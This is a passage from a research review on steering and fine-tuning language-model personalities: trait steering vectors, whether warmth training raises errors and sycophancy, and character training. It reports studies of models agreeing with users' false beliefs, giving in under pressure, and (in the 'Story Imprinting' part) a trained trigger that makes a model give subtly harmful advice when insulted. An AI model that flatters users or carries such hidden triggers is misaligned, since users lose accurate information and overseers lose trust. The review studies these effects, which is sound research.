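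Feng and colleagues also let the model choose its own settings before each reply in a role-play, with a strength between −2 and 2 for each of the Big Five traits. A judge preferred the steered replies to unsteered ones in 73% to 91% of comparisons, depending on the model. When the researchers allowed only −1, 0 and 1, the figure for Qwen2.5 7B fell from 83% to 75%, so a menu with only More, Default and Less may work less well than a finer scale. The settings changed with every message, so this doesn't test the slider hypothesis.

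### Training each vector to work with the others

Adding vectors doesn't always work so well. In *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier for each Big Five trait to use the model's activations to tell text high in the trait from text low in it. They used the direction that best separated the two as the steering vector, and gave each trait its own layer.

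Trait vectors can interfere with each other when several are active at once. Suppose extraversion is applied at layer 12 and neuroticism at layer 16. The neuroticism classifier was trained on ordinary activations, but the extraversion vector changes the activations that reach layer 16, so they no longer resemble the training data. The direction that separated anxious text from calm text may no longer do so. Each additional vector changes the activations further, and the text can become incoherent before the traits have changed much.

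Sequential adaptive steering addresses this problem by training the vectors in order. The first classifier learns from ordinary activations. The second learns from a mixture of ordinary activations and activations steered by the first vector at random strengths, and so on for each new trait. Because the earlier settings vary at random during training, each new classifier has to find a direction that works regardless of them. Training the vectors this way also made them much closer to orthogonal.

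Hoppe and colleagues then tried to make Llama 3 8B more extraverted, more neurotic and less agreeable at once. Each trait is scored from 1 to 5. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model, so a sharp rise usually means the writing has deteriorated.

| Method | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Agreeableness | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 | 9.95 |
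| Vectors trained separately | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 | 27.16 |
| Vectors trained in sequence | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 | 14.54 |

The separately trained vectors barely changed the personality and nearly tripled the perplexity. Training the vectors in sequence changed all three traits considerably, and accuracy on two general ability tests stayed the same. But perplexity rose by 46%, just under the researchers' 50% limit.

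The experiment is much narrower than the word "sliders" suggests. The researchers had the model respond to questionnaire statements, such as being talkative or worrying a lot, capped each reply at 20 tokens (about 15 words), and used GPT-4 to score the replies. The results therefore show that steering can change how a model describes itself in a sentence. The research on persona prompts found that this may differ from how a model behaves. The table also covers only one combination of traits and omits openness and conscientiousness, which were supposed to stay the same.

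Hoppe and colleagues note that the more traits are active, the less strongly a developer can safely steer each one. Adding sliders to capture more of a target model's character would therefore reduce the safe range of each one.

### Correlated traits

Other researchers found that traits are much harder to separate. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, made a vector for each Big Five trait from text labelled high or low in that trait. They steered at two layers, one they chose in advance for each trait and one a program picked for each prompt. This hybrid method shifted single traits well in five models of 4 to 24 billion parameters.

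The trait vectors were far from orthogonal. Extraversion and openness had a cosine similarity of 0.682, so moving the activations 5 units along openness would also move them 3.4 units along extraversion. Agreeableness and neuroticism had a cosine similarity of −0.554, and the neuroticism vector also pointed away from those of the other three traits. In each of the four models analysed, three directions accounted for 93% to 96% of the variation among the five vectors. If the vectors had been orthogonal and equally long, three directions could have accounted for at most 75%.

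When the researchers made all five vectors orthogonal, steering became much weaker, though they don't report by how much. They suspect that the traits share components the model needs to write coherently, and that removing these produces activations the model can't use. They instead removed the overlap only where the cosine was above 0.5.

Three of the same researchers then tested directly whether steering one trait with orthogonal vectors leaves the others unchanged. In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) steered each trait up and then down by the same amount in Llama 3 8B and Ministral 8B. Each model answered interview questions based on a Big Five questionnaire, and GPT-4o mini scored the answers from 1 to 5 for all five traits. The effect on each trait is its score under upward steering minus its score under downward steering, so it can be at most 4 points.

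They did this with the original vectors and with several adjusted sets. In one set, they changed all five vectors together until the cosines between them were practically zero. The table shows the results for that set in Llama, with a row for each steered trait and a column for the change in each score.

| Steered trait | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Openness | Conscientiousness | Neuroticism |
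|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 1.25 | 1.88 | −0.38 | −2.50 |
| Agreeableness | 2.44 | 3.67 | 2.89 | 2.78 | −3.11 |
| Openness | 3.00 | 2.70 | 2.90 | 1.90 | −3.00 |
| Conscientiousness | −1.11 | 2.56 | 1.44 | 2.89 | −2.00 |
| Neuroticism | −1.63 | −3.13 | −1.38 | −2.50 | 3.25 |

Steering one trait also moved the others. On average, the steered trait moved by 3.14 points and each of the others by 2.18. If the traits were independent, every number off the diagonal would be 0. Steering openness changed extraversion and neuroticism slightly more than it changed openness. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that steering moves the model along something like a broad social axis, with neuroticism at one end and the other four traits at the other.

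Making the vectors orthogonal reduced side effects only a little. The average of each vector's largest side effect fell from 3.1 points to 2.9 in Llama and from 2.6 to 2.2 in Ministral. The steered traits moved about as far as before, but the writing became less fluent. For high extraversion, the fluency score was 3.8 out of 5 or lower with the adjusted vectors in at least one version, compared with 4.9 in the earlier study.

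This group's two studies thus differ on whether orthogonal vectors steer less strongly, possibly because of how the vectors were made orthogonal. In another version, Bhandari and colleagues removed the overlaps one trait at a time instead of adjusting all five together. Steering Llama towards extraversion then lowered its extraversion by 3.1 points, apparently because the calculation had reversed the vector.

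Side effects this large are hard to offset. Suppose the effects in the table simply add together, and a user wants 2 more points of extraversion with no change in neuroticism. By the same calculation as for overlapping vectors, the user would have to move the extraversion setting by 1.15 times its full range and the neuroticism setting by 0.88 times its full range. The extraversion setting doesn't go that far, and the combination would also lower conscientiousness by about 2.6 points.

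Some of the interference may come from steering too hard, however. The 2025 study includes a reply from a model steered towards low conscientiousness that was supposed to be planning an essay. The reply starts with a plan to copy something from the internet, switches to playing video games instead, and ends with complaints that everyone fails and that the model's brain hurts. A judge could fairly call it neurotic and disagreeable as well as careless. A milder setting might have produced a slightly disorganised plan and no outburst.

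The traits also overlap by definition. In the same study, the judge's instructions listed positive emotion as a sign of extraversion and negative emotion as a sign of neuroticism. A more cheerful reply will therefore tend to raise the extraversion score and lower the neuroticism score, even if the vectors separate the two traits cleanly.

### A vector for two traits together

A researcher can make a single vector for a combination of two traits and see how it differs from the sum of the two traits' separate vectors. Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, using eight traits from Carl Jung's theory of psychological types, such as introverted thinking (checking that ideas are logical) and extraverted intuition (coming up with possibilities). Psychologists have criticised this way of describing people, and the researchers use it only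 as a set of labels.

They had a model play more than 2,100 fictional characters, including Jay Gatsby and Sancho Panza, and answer a questionnaire as each one. To make a vector for a single trait, they took the usual difference in average activations, here between the ten characters with the highest scores and the ten with the lowest. To make a joint vector for two traits, they did the same with the sum of the two scores. They then looked for the combination of the single vectors that came closest to the joint one:

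u₁₂ = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + r

Here u₁ and u₂ are the single vectors, u₁₂ is the joint vector, w₁ and w₂ are the best-fitting weights, and r is the part of the joint vector that no combination of the single vectors can reproduce. Since the joint vector has length 1, r has length 0 if the single vectors can reproduce all of it and 1 if they can reproduce none of it. The table gives the average length of r for twelve pairs of traits. For comparison, the researchers also tried to reproduce random vectors and the joint vectors for unrelated traits.

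| Vector to reproduce | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint vector for the same two traits | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Joint vector for unrelated traits | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| Random vector | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

These figures are lengths, not percentages of the vector. By Pythagoras's theorem, a remainder of 0.38 means that the best combination of the single vectors is about 0.92 units long and points about 22 degrees away from the joint vector. So in Llama, adding the two single vectors in the right proportions reproduces most of the joint vector. Remainders varied widely between pairs, from 0.24 to 0.65. The worst pair in all three models was introverted sensing and extraverted intuition, or roughly, relying on past experience while looking for new possibilities.

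Gemma's vectors resemble one another more in general, so even unrelated traits left a remainder of only 0.38. In half of the pairs, one of the weights was 0.15 or less, so the "joint" vector was almost the same as the vector for one of the traits. For these reasons, Gemma's low average doesn't mean that its traits combine better.

Zai and colleagues compared the vectors themselves but not their effects on behaviour. The joint vector for introverted thinking and extraverted intuition moved both scores in Llama, but the researchers didn't steer with the best combination of single vectors to check whether it worked as well. A geometrically small part of the joint vector could affect behaviour a great deal or not at all. It could also be partly noise, because each vector depends on only 20 characters. Remaking the joint vector from 20 different characters would show how much it varies by chance.

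### Why the results disagree

Researchers can clearly move two or three traits together in small models, but their results differ on how much the other traits move as a result. They differ most on how agreeableness affects extraversion. Each added point of agreeableness raised extraversion by 0.11 points in Feng and colleagues' test and by 0.66 points in the table from Bhandari and colleagues.

Much of this gap could be due to how far each study steered its model. Feng and colleagues moved an already kind model between 85 and 98 on a 100-point scale, while Bhandari and colleagues moved theirs by 3.67 out of a possible 4 points. A hostile reply is unlikely to seem sociable, but a kind reply can become kinder without becoming more outgoing. Someone trying to copy one polished chatbot with another would probably stay within a narrow range, so the smaller figure may be the better guide for that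 purpose.

The text used to make the vectors matters too. Both studies by Bhandari's group and the one by Hoppe and colleagues used BIG5-CHAT, a collection of dialogue labelled by trait, and both groups found a strong overlap between extraversion and openness. Frising and Balcells found nearly orthogonal directions, but they used text from a larger Llama model playing fictional characters. So part of the overlap could come from BIG5-CHAT, if its outgoing speakers also tend to be curious, rather than from how models represent personality.

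The choice of traits could matter for a similar reason. Frising and Balcells point out that each Big Five trait combines quite different questionnaire items, so its vector is an average over them. A narrower trait such as compassion may be easier to isolate than agreeableness. Some traits may also combine better than others. Zeng and colleagues sorted traits into those a model already shows and those that steering can add, and found that the result of steering two traits together depended on which kind each one was.

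The studies also steered at different layers, which can make a large difference. In Feng and colleagues' tests, the careless vector raised carelessness to 84 at layer 20, but to 16 at layer 15 and 18 at layer 25 with the same strength. They added all their vectors at a single layer, while Hoppe and colleagues spread theirs over several, where each could disturb the next. This may be why separately made vectors worked together in Feng and colleagues' study but not in Hoppe and colleagues'.

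The type of vector may also have contributed to that failure. Hoppe and colleagues took their vectors from trained classifiers. *The Steerable Self* compared several ways of steering the Big Five in small Llama models and found such vectors unreliable, while ordinary activation steering gave the most consistent results. Hoppe and colleagues' comparison shows that training classifier vectors in sequence helps, but it doesn't show that every set of separately made vectors will fail when combined.

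To separate these explanations, researchers could make vectors by each method in the same model and measure how each vector affects every other trait at mild and extreme strengths. They could then turn on all five settings together and check whether the single-trait results predict the combined scores, as Feng and colleagues found with two vectors. The replies would need to be longer than a sentence and come from ordinary conversations, where someone using the copy would notice that turning up one trait had changed another.

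## Does more warmth bring more sycophancy and more errors?

Someone who misses an affectionate model will probably start by turning up the warmth of its replacement. If the extra warmth also makes the replacement agree with false claims or get facts wrong, it will match the original's tone but be less reliable. Some warm models clearly make more mistakes, but researchers disagree about whether the cause is the warmth itself or the method used to produce it.

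### Five models trained to be warmer

For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher started with 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT. They had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's 3,667 replies with more empathy, reassurance and informal language but the same facts. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Small, Qwen2.5 32B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o.

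The researchers measured warmth by comparing how probable a reply was after phrases like "My friend said" and "The stranger said". This score rose sharply over the first two passes through the training data and then levelled off, so they tested the models after two passes. Human raters also found the new models' replies warmer.

Each model answered 500 trivia questions, 500 on common misconceptions, 500 on medicine and 125 on conspiracy theories and similar disinformation. GPT-4o marked the free-text answers. Warm training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on the medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on trivia. After allowing for differences between models and tasks, Ibrahim and colleagues put the average rise at 7.43 points. The original models had error rates between 4% and 35%, so the relative increase was about 60% on average.

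Some of the mistakes are odd. When a user asked for the deadliest war that the United States did not take part in, the warm GPT-4o named the Second World War and added that the United States had played a significant role in it.

The researchers then added a sentence about the user to each question. When users said they were sad, the warm models' error rate was 11.9 points higher than the originals'. When users expressed admiration for the model, the gap shrank to 5.2 points. Anger and happiness made no clear difference.

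They also had users state a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." The warm models' error rate was then 11 points higher than the originals', and 12.1 points higher if the user also expressed an emotion. Not all of the 11 points are sycophancy, because the warm models make more errors even when users don't state a false belief. An earlier version of the study, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher's *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), puts that gap at 7.6 points, so the false belief added about 3.4 points.

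The *Nature* abstract reports that error rates rose by 10 to 30 points. That range is hard to reconcile with an average rise of 7.43 points, and seems to describe the worse cases. The 2025 version gives each model's results in 18 situations, averaged over the four tasks. The table shows how many points warm training added to the error rate in four of those situations.

| Model | Plain question | User states a false belief | Sad user | Sad user states a false belief |
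|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.3 | 5.2 | 13.0 | 15.1 |
| Mistral Small | 15.1 | 13.4 | 9.2 | 13.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 9.7 | 13.2 | 20.8 | 27.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.8 | 4.5 | 11.5 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 6.8 | 2.3 | 6.9 |

The rise was 10 points or more in 32 of the 90 combinations of model and situation, and 28 of those 32 involved Mistral or Qwen. The rise never reached 10 points for GPT-4o, the most accurate of the five models. Sad users made the gap much wider for Qwen and both Llama models, but narrower for Mistral and GPT-4o.

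### What else could have caused the errors

Warm training barely changed the models' scores on tests of general knowledge and arithmetic, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before, so general damage from the training probably doesn't explain their extra errors. Their replies were shorter, and shorter replies contained slightly more errors, but adjusting for length only reduced the average rise in errors from 7.43 points to 6.99.

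Fewer refusals could explain a little of the rise in errors. Ibrahim and colleagues left refusals out of the error rates, except on the disinformation questions. Llama 70B declined 633 of 14,000 medical prompts before warm training and only 50 after it, and Llama 8B changed similarly. If the Llama models couldn't answer most of the questions they stopped declining, attempting them would raise the error rate, though by no more than about five points on the medical questions. Qwen and Mistral declined slightly more medical prompts after warm training, so this can't explain the rise in their errors.

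The most important control was "cold" training. Ibrahim and colleagues trained Qwen, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations, but with direct, concise and emotionally neutral replies. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the originals'. GPT-4o wrote both sets of replies, making the cold ones by removing the warmth from the warm ones, so their content was nearly the same. On plain questions, warm training lowered Qwen's accuracy by 9.7 points, and cold training lowered it by 1.2.

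The errors therefore weren't an inevitable result of fine-tuning on these conversations. But the fine-tuning might have reduced accuracy in a way that the cold style offset, since a model trained to give only information may answer more accurately. Cold training raised Llama 70B's accuracy on plain questions by 7.1 points, so a cold style isn't necessarily a neutral comparison. Training the models on the original replies would be a better one.

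### The same conversations without the warmth

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They rebuilt the collection at about ten times the size, with 15,870 conversations, and prepared three versions. The first kept the original replies, the second made every reply warm, and the third matched the tone to the request: direct for facts, maths and code, firm for correcting the user, professional for medicine and safety, and warm for emotional support. They trained three 8-billion-parameter models on each version.

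They also assembled 4,803 "task-aligned" examples from the training portions of datasets similar to their tests. They made only a warm version and a tone-matched version of these.

The table shows the average change in accuracy across the three models on trivia, common misconceptions and medical questions. It also shows each model's honesty score. The researchers used 125 prompts to press each model to assert falsehoods, for example by requesting an article proving that the moon landing was a hoax. The score is the percentage of prompts on which the model stayed honest about what it believed.

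| Training | Change in factual accuracy (points) | Honesty, Llama 3.1 | Honesty, Qwen3 | Honesty, DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50 | 31 | 68 |
| Conversations, original replies | −6.3 | 34 | 63 | 42 |
| Conversations, all warm | −5.9 | 42 | 65 | 57 |
| Conversations, tone-matched | −5.8 | 70 | 68 | 72 |
| Task-aligned, all warm | −0.6 | 27 | 22 | 55 |
| Task-aligned, tone-matched | −1.9 | 42 | 51 | 62 |

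The original replies reduced factual accuracy as much as the warm ones did. They also lowered arithmetic scores more in two of the models. Llama's score fell by 14 points with the original replies and rose by 2 with the warm ones, while DeepSeek's fell by 27 with the original replies and 23 with the warm ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main problem is a mismatch between long, rambling conversations and short test questions. Their task-aligned examples removed most of that mismatch, and most of the loss in factual accuracy disappeared even when every reply was warm.

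The honesty scores support the paper's title less well. Uniformly warm training on the task-aligned examples lowered honesty in all three models, from 50 to 27 in Llama, 31 to 22 in Qwen3 and 68 to 55 in DeepSeek. Qwen3's drop was only about 11 prompts and might be chance, but Llama's is too large to be chance. Matching the tone to the task gave higher scores than uniform warmth in every model, although Llama and DeepSeek still scored below their starting points.

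Even so, these figures don't isolate the effect of warmth. GPT-4o wrote new answers for both task-aligned versions, so the answers may differ in content as well as tone. The tone-matched set also included firm corrections of mistaken users, which teach a model to disagree. And there was no neutral version to show what the task-aligned examples would have done alone. In the experiment that did have a neutral version, the warm replies left all three models more honest than the original replies did.

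Matching the tone to the task improved honesty but not factual accuracy. The tone-matched conversations reduced accuracy about as much as the others, and the tone-matched task-aligned examples did slightly worse than the warm ones.

Another reason for caution is that the task-aligned training may have done less harm because it added less warmth. On a five-point scale for empathy in replies to counselling questions, the warm conversations raised Llama's score by 0.81 and DeepSeek's by 0.94. The warm task-aligned examples raised them by 0.14 and 0.09, and lowered Qwen3's by 0.39. Other measures of empathy showed clearer gains, but this experiment doesn't show that a developer can do almost no harm while adding as much warmth as Ibrahim and colleagues did.

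### What each control rules out

The two studies differ in more than their controls.

| | Ibrahim and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Five, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o | Three, all with 8 billion parameters |
| Training data | 1,617 conversations | 15,870 conversations, or 4,803 task-aligned examples |
| Compared warm replies with | Cold replies | Original or tone-matched replies |
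| Factual answers | Free text | Multiple choice or an exact match |
| Users stating false beliefs about facts | Yes | No |

The original-reply control shows that this kind of training can harm a small model without any added warmth. A researcher who compares a warm model only with its untrained version may therefore blame warmth for damage the training would have done anyway. But the control doesn't measure how much of the *Nature* result came from that damage. Shi and colleagues used about ten times as many conversations as Ibrahim and colleagues used for their open models, and twice the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights). Heavier training can do more harm regardless of warmth, which might hide a smaller effect of warmth itself.

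The control replies also came from different models, the versions of ChatGPT in use by 2023, while GPT-4o wrote the warm replies. If the warm models benefited from learning from a better model, warmth would look less harmful than it is.

Cold training avoids this problem, because GPT-4o wrote both the warm and the cold replies. Cold training also left Qwen and GPT-4o close to their original accuracy. If the conversations had caused all the harm, the cold style would have had to cancel that harm almost exactly in both models. That is possible, but the simpler explanation is that warmth itself had an effect.

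The reply gives the least evidence about sycophancy. Its test asked for opinions on philosophy, politics and research after the user had stated a view. The untrained models already chose the user's view 94% to 96% of the time, so warmth could hardly make them worse. When the researchers added emotional sentences to factual questions, the warm task-aligned versions of Llama and DeepSeek stayed within 4 points of the untrained models, far better than most of the *Nature* models did with sad users. But no user in that experiment stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France, so it did not test whether warm models agree with users' factual errors.

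Shi and colleagues also criticise the warmth score based on friends and strangers. It gave the higher score to the reply that people found more empathetic in only 31% of pairs, mainly because it tended to score short neutral replies higher. Human raters had confirmed that the *Nature* models became warmer, so this criticism matters less.

Researchers could run the missing experiment fairly simply by training the five *Nature* models on warm, cold and original versions of the same conversations, with the same amount of training on each. They would then ask the same questions with and without false beliefs. GPT-4o would also have to rewrite the original replies without changing their tone, so that all three versions had the same writer.

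### Asking for warmth in a prompt

ChatGPT's warmth setting probably works through an instruction, so the closest comparison is with tests that prompt models to be warm. Ibrahim and colleagues told three of their models to write like the user's closest and most supportive friend. Errors often rose, but less than after fine-tuning, and less consistently. In the detailed results from 2025, Qwen became less accurate in all 18 situations, by 4.1 points on plain questions and 9.3 points when the user stated a false belief. Llama 70B became more accurate in 15 of the 18, and lost accuracy only when a user who stated a false belief was also angry, sad or facing high stakes.

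Shi and colleagues tested the same friend prompt and several others on GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives each model's empathy score, on a scale of 1 to 5, and its accuracy on common misconceptions and medical questions.

| Prompt | GPT-4o mini: empathy | Misconceptions | Medical | Llama 8B: empathy | Misconceptions | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No emotional language | 3.67 | 82.0% | 75.6% | 3.47 | 74.3% | 55.0% |
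| Moderate warmth | 4.18 | 82.3% | 75.2% | 4.04 | 73.7% | 53.0% |
| Extreme warmth | 4.73 | 81.1% | 74.4% | 4.69 | 67.7% | 51.6% |
| Closest friend | 4.34 | 80.9% | 73.2% | 4.67 | 57.9% | 42.6% |
| Accuracy first, then warmth | 3.79 | 85.3% | 76.6% | 3.78 | 79.9% | 58.6% |

Moderate warmth barely lowered GPT-4o mini's scores on these questions. Llama's scores fell more, but the drop depended on how the prompt asked for warmth as well as how much warmth resulted. The extreme and friend prompts made Llama about equally empathetic, yet it scored 9 or 10 points lower with the friend prompt than with the extreme one. Because these were multiple-choice tests, an effusive model may sometimes have lost points by not giving its answer in the required form. That can't be the whole explanation, because the friend prompt also halved Llama's score on medical problems that it answered in its own words,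 from 43.4% to 21.7%.

The pattern was reversed for arithmetic. The friend prompt lowered GPT-4o mini's accuracy from 91.5% to 84.6% but raised Llama's from 39.0% to 64.6%, perhaps because its detailed instructions helped the weaker model organise its reasoning. A warmth setting that is harmless in one model could therefore be harmful in another, which matters to a user whose chatbot changes model every few months.

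Telling the models to put accuracy first improved both sets of scores in the table. But it added only a little empathy, so it didn't solve the problem of making models much warmer without a trade-off. Another prompt asked for warmth only with emotionally sensitive topics and told the model not to add "unnecessary" warmth elsewhere. With that prompt, GPT-4o mini became less empathetic than the unemotional version even in counselling, where the prompt asked for warmth.

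### Separate directions for agreement and praise

Warm replies can contain several things that people call sycophancy. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) studied three behaviours: agreeing with a false claim, agreeing with a true one, and praising the user. If a user claims that 18 − 12 = 5, for example, a model might agree, call the user brilliant, or do both. The researchers used sums and simple facts that the model could answer correctly by itself, so ignorance couldn't explain why it agreed with a false claim.

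Each behaviour's steering vector was the usual difference in average activations. In the early layers of Qwen3 30B, the vectors for agreeing with true claims and agreeing with false ones had a cosine similarity of about 0.99, so the model represented agreement in nearly the same way whether or not the claim was true. The similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat after layer 30. The praise vector stayed nearly orthogonal to both throughout.

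Steering mostly changed one behaviour at a time. Averaged over the layers, the vector for false agreement changed the rate of false agreement by 16.6 points, and the larger of its two side effects was 1.0 point. The separation was weaker for praise in Llama 3.1 8B, where a 38.8-point change came with a 7.9-point side effect. It was also weaker in more realistic conversations, where a user kept pressing a false belief over several turns. The vector for false agreement made the model agree with the user earlier, while the vector for true agreement barely changed the timing. But both made the model reverse its position more often, by 0.14 and 0.10 reversals per conversation respectively.

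The *Nature* result is compatible with a model having separate directions for warmth and for agreeing with false claims. Suppose the two directions are orthogonal, and we write the model's position along them as a pair of numbers, warmth first. Its neutral replies average (1, 1). Its warm replies average (4, 2), where the second number is higher because people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting each other. The difference is (3, 1), so a steering vector made from these replies adds one unit of false agreement for every three of warmth. Fine-tuning on warm replies may push the model in a similar direction. Someone who knows the second direction can remove that component from the vector and steer by (3, 0) instead.

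Training a model on warm replies can make it more sycophantic and error-prone even if those replies contain no errors. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the model may already have learned to associate warmth with accommodation, either from human writing or from human raters who preferred warmth to correctness. Training it to sound like a close friend could then also make it reluctant to contradict users. Vennemeyer and colleagues avoided linking praise with agreement in their own examples by varying the two independently, but in ordinary conversations they may go together.

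### Warm replies to difficult users

If the link comes from the data, different data should weaken it. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, tested this with compliance, meaning a model's willingness to help with harmful requests. They rewrote the users' messages in a set of conversations to be blunt and sceptical, and paired them with warm, calming replies in which the assistant stayed friendly without simply going along with the user.

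After training on these conversations, four small models were warmer and complied with harmful requests less often. Ordinary warm training had mixed results and made some models more compliant. Changing only the users' messages also made the models safer, but left some colder. The kind of warmth in the examples therefore mattered, although complying with harmful requests isn't the same as agreeing with a mistaken user.

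Cheung and Yang also measured the angle between each model's directions for warmth and compliance. Before training, it was about 32 degrees in Llama and close to 90 in the other three models. The measurements offer little support for their argument that their training separates the two directions. Ordinary warm training also brought Llama's angle close to 90 degrees, and in Qwen it separated the directions slightly more than their method did. The angle therefore doesn't explain why their models were safer, and Cheung and Yang call this evidence exploratory.

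### When less sycophancy means less listening

A user could tell a warm but overly agreeable host to keep to its answers when challenged, but a model that never revises its answers is also a poor adviser. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured both problems in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*. A model first answered a question. If its answer was right, the user named a wrong one and asked, "Are you sure?" If its answer was wrong, the model received a note with evidence for the correct one.

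Llama 3.1 8B initially gave up 70.5% of its correct answers under pressure and corrected 60.7% of its wrong ones when shown evidence. The researchers then trained it to resist pressure, using pairs of better and worse replies. On a set of fact-checking questions, it then gave in less often, by 32.9 points, but its acceptance of good evidence fell by 53.7 points. When the user presented the same evidence as their own opinion, acceptance fell by 48.9 points.

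Training on both goals together often worked better. On questions about obscure subjects, Llama gave in 46.9 points less often and accepted evidence 13.5 points more often. But joint training failed to improve both in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset.

Ma and colleagues found that giving in to pressure and responding to evidence relied on many of the same model components, and that the steering vectors for the two behaviors pointed in similar directions. Making the vectors orthogonal brought only modest improvements, which varied by model. The study made a different comparison from that of Vennemeyer and colleagues, although the findings seem to conflict. Vennemeyer and colleagues compared ways of agreeing when the model already knew the answer, whereas Ma and colleagues compared abandoning an answer for a good reason with abandoning one without a good reason.

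This complicates offsetting extra warmth with extra candour when copying a character. The adjusted host might match the target's tone and resistance to flattery, yet dismiss a good argument that the target would have accepted. Ratings for warmth and sycophancy would not show the difference.

### Three meanings of "entangled"

The evidence suggests that a model can become warmer without becoming less accurate. With a moderately warm prompt, GPT-4o mini became more empathetic and answered factual questions about as well as before. A reply can also be kind and still tell someone that they are wrong. But if the target's warmth consists partly of agreeing with people, a faithful copy would have to agree too, even though a more honest host would be a better adviser.

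The best reading of the *Nature* study, especially its contrast between warm and cold training, is that warmth and accommodation go together in ordinary training data, so developers get both by default unless they take steps to prevent it. This also fits the separate steering directions and the models that learned from warm replies to difficult users. How strong this default is remains unclear, because the original-reply control suggests that some of the errors in such experiments come from the fine-tuning itself.

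Entanglement can also come from the method used to make a model warmer. Llama 70B usually became more accurate with a warm prompt and less accurate after warm fine-tuning. Two prompts that made Llama 8B equally empathetic had very different side effects. When Shi and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5 7B mainly for empathy in a single trial, its trivia and honesty scores each fell by about 6 points, while its score on common misconceptions stayed the same.

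ChatGPT's users can't choose the method behind its warmth setting, and none of these studies tested that setting or any model released in 2026. Users can run a rough check themselves by asking questions they know the answers to, stating a wrong answer each time, and comparing the replies with warmth set to More and to Less. The check should also include giving the model good evidence when it is wrong, to see whether it still corrects itself.

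## Can fine-tuning copy a character that settings cannot?

Personality settings require a list of traits. Someone has to decide that warmth matters and find a way to raise it, and even then the host may not show warmth where the target would. Fine-tuning can work without such a list. A developer collects requests and the target's replies to them, then adjusts the host's weights to make those replies more likely.

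As before, T(y | x) is the probability that the target answers x with y, and H(y | x) is the same probability for the host. Training lowers the average of −log H(y | x) over the collected replies. The average can't usually reach zero, because the target's replies are partly random and no host can predict them perfectly. For a given x, the host's remaining room for improvement is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

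KL = Σ T(y | x) log [T(y | x) / H(y | x)]

The KL divergence is zero only when the host and target are equally likely to give each reply, which is the strictest standard of faithfulness. It also limits the total variation distance (TV), since TV ≤ √(KL/2) with natural logarithms. In the earlier example of a user who is wrong, where TV was 0.3, the divergence is about 0.26. If training reduced the divergence to 0.02, TV would be at most 0.1, and the best judge of a single reply would be right at most 55% of the time.

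This calculation compares replies situation by situation and doesn't involve traits, so a host that is equally warm with everyone can learn to be warmer with grieving users and cooler with mistaken ones. But the calculation covers only the kinds of situation in the examples. In other situations the host has to generalise, and its replies may differ from the target's.

Fine-tuning can teach a model to behave a certain way only in specific situations. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about one person helping another. In 100 of the stories, the helper responds to an insult by giving subtly harmful advice. After training, GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16% of ordinary conversations in which a simulated user insulted it, and in none in which the user stayed polite. A slider that added the same amount of harmfulness to every conversation could not produce that pattern.

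### Training from a written description

Developers can also train a character without having a target model. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, published the first open version of the character training that AI companies do in private. (Lambert was one of the researchers, and his comparison of prompts, steering and fine-tuning comes from this work.) They gave each of three small models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, eleven different personas: sarcastic, humorous, remorseful, nonchalant, impulsive, sycophantic, mathematical, poetic, loving, "flourishing" (candid and concerned for humanity) and "misaligned" (secretly malicious). Each persona took three steps:

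1. The researchers wrote a constitution, a list of about ten first-person statements. One in the humorous constitution says that the assistant is not afraid to tease gently.
2. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, read the constitution and answered a set of requests in character. The small model answered the same requests without the constitution. Training then made the small model favour the larger model's replies over its own.
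3. The small model wrote 10,000 reflections on its new character, such as a Wikipedia-style biography of itself, and held 2,000 conversations with another copy of itself. The researchers trained it further on these texts.

The second step could help with copying because it trains the host away from its default replies as well as towards new ones. A persona prompt describes new behaviour but often leaves the host's habits in place.

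To test how well the characters lasted, the researchers had the original model answer a request. The user then said "Tell me more," and the trained model had to continue from that out-of-character answer. A classifier tried to identify the persona from the continuation, and the first two rows of the table give its F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1. The other rows show how often a judge found the fully trained model's replies more coherent than the alternative.

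| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona recognised, after steps 1 and 2 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Persona recognised, after all three steps | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| More coherent than a persona prompt | 89% | 93% | 57% |
| More coherent than activation steering | 78% | 94% | 82% |

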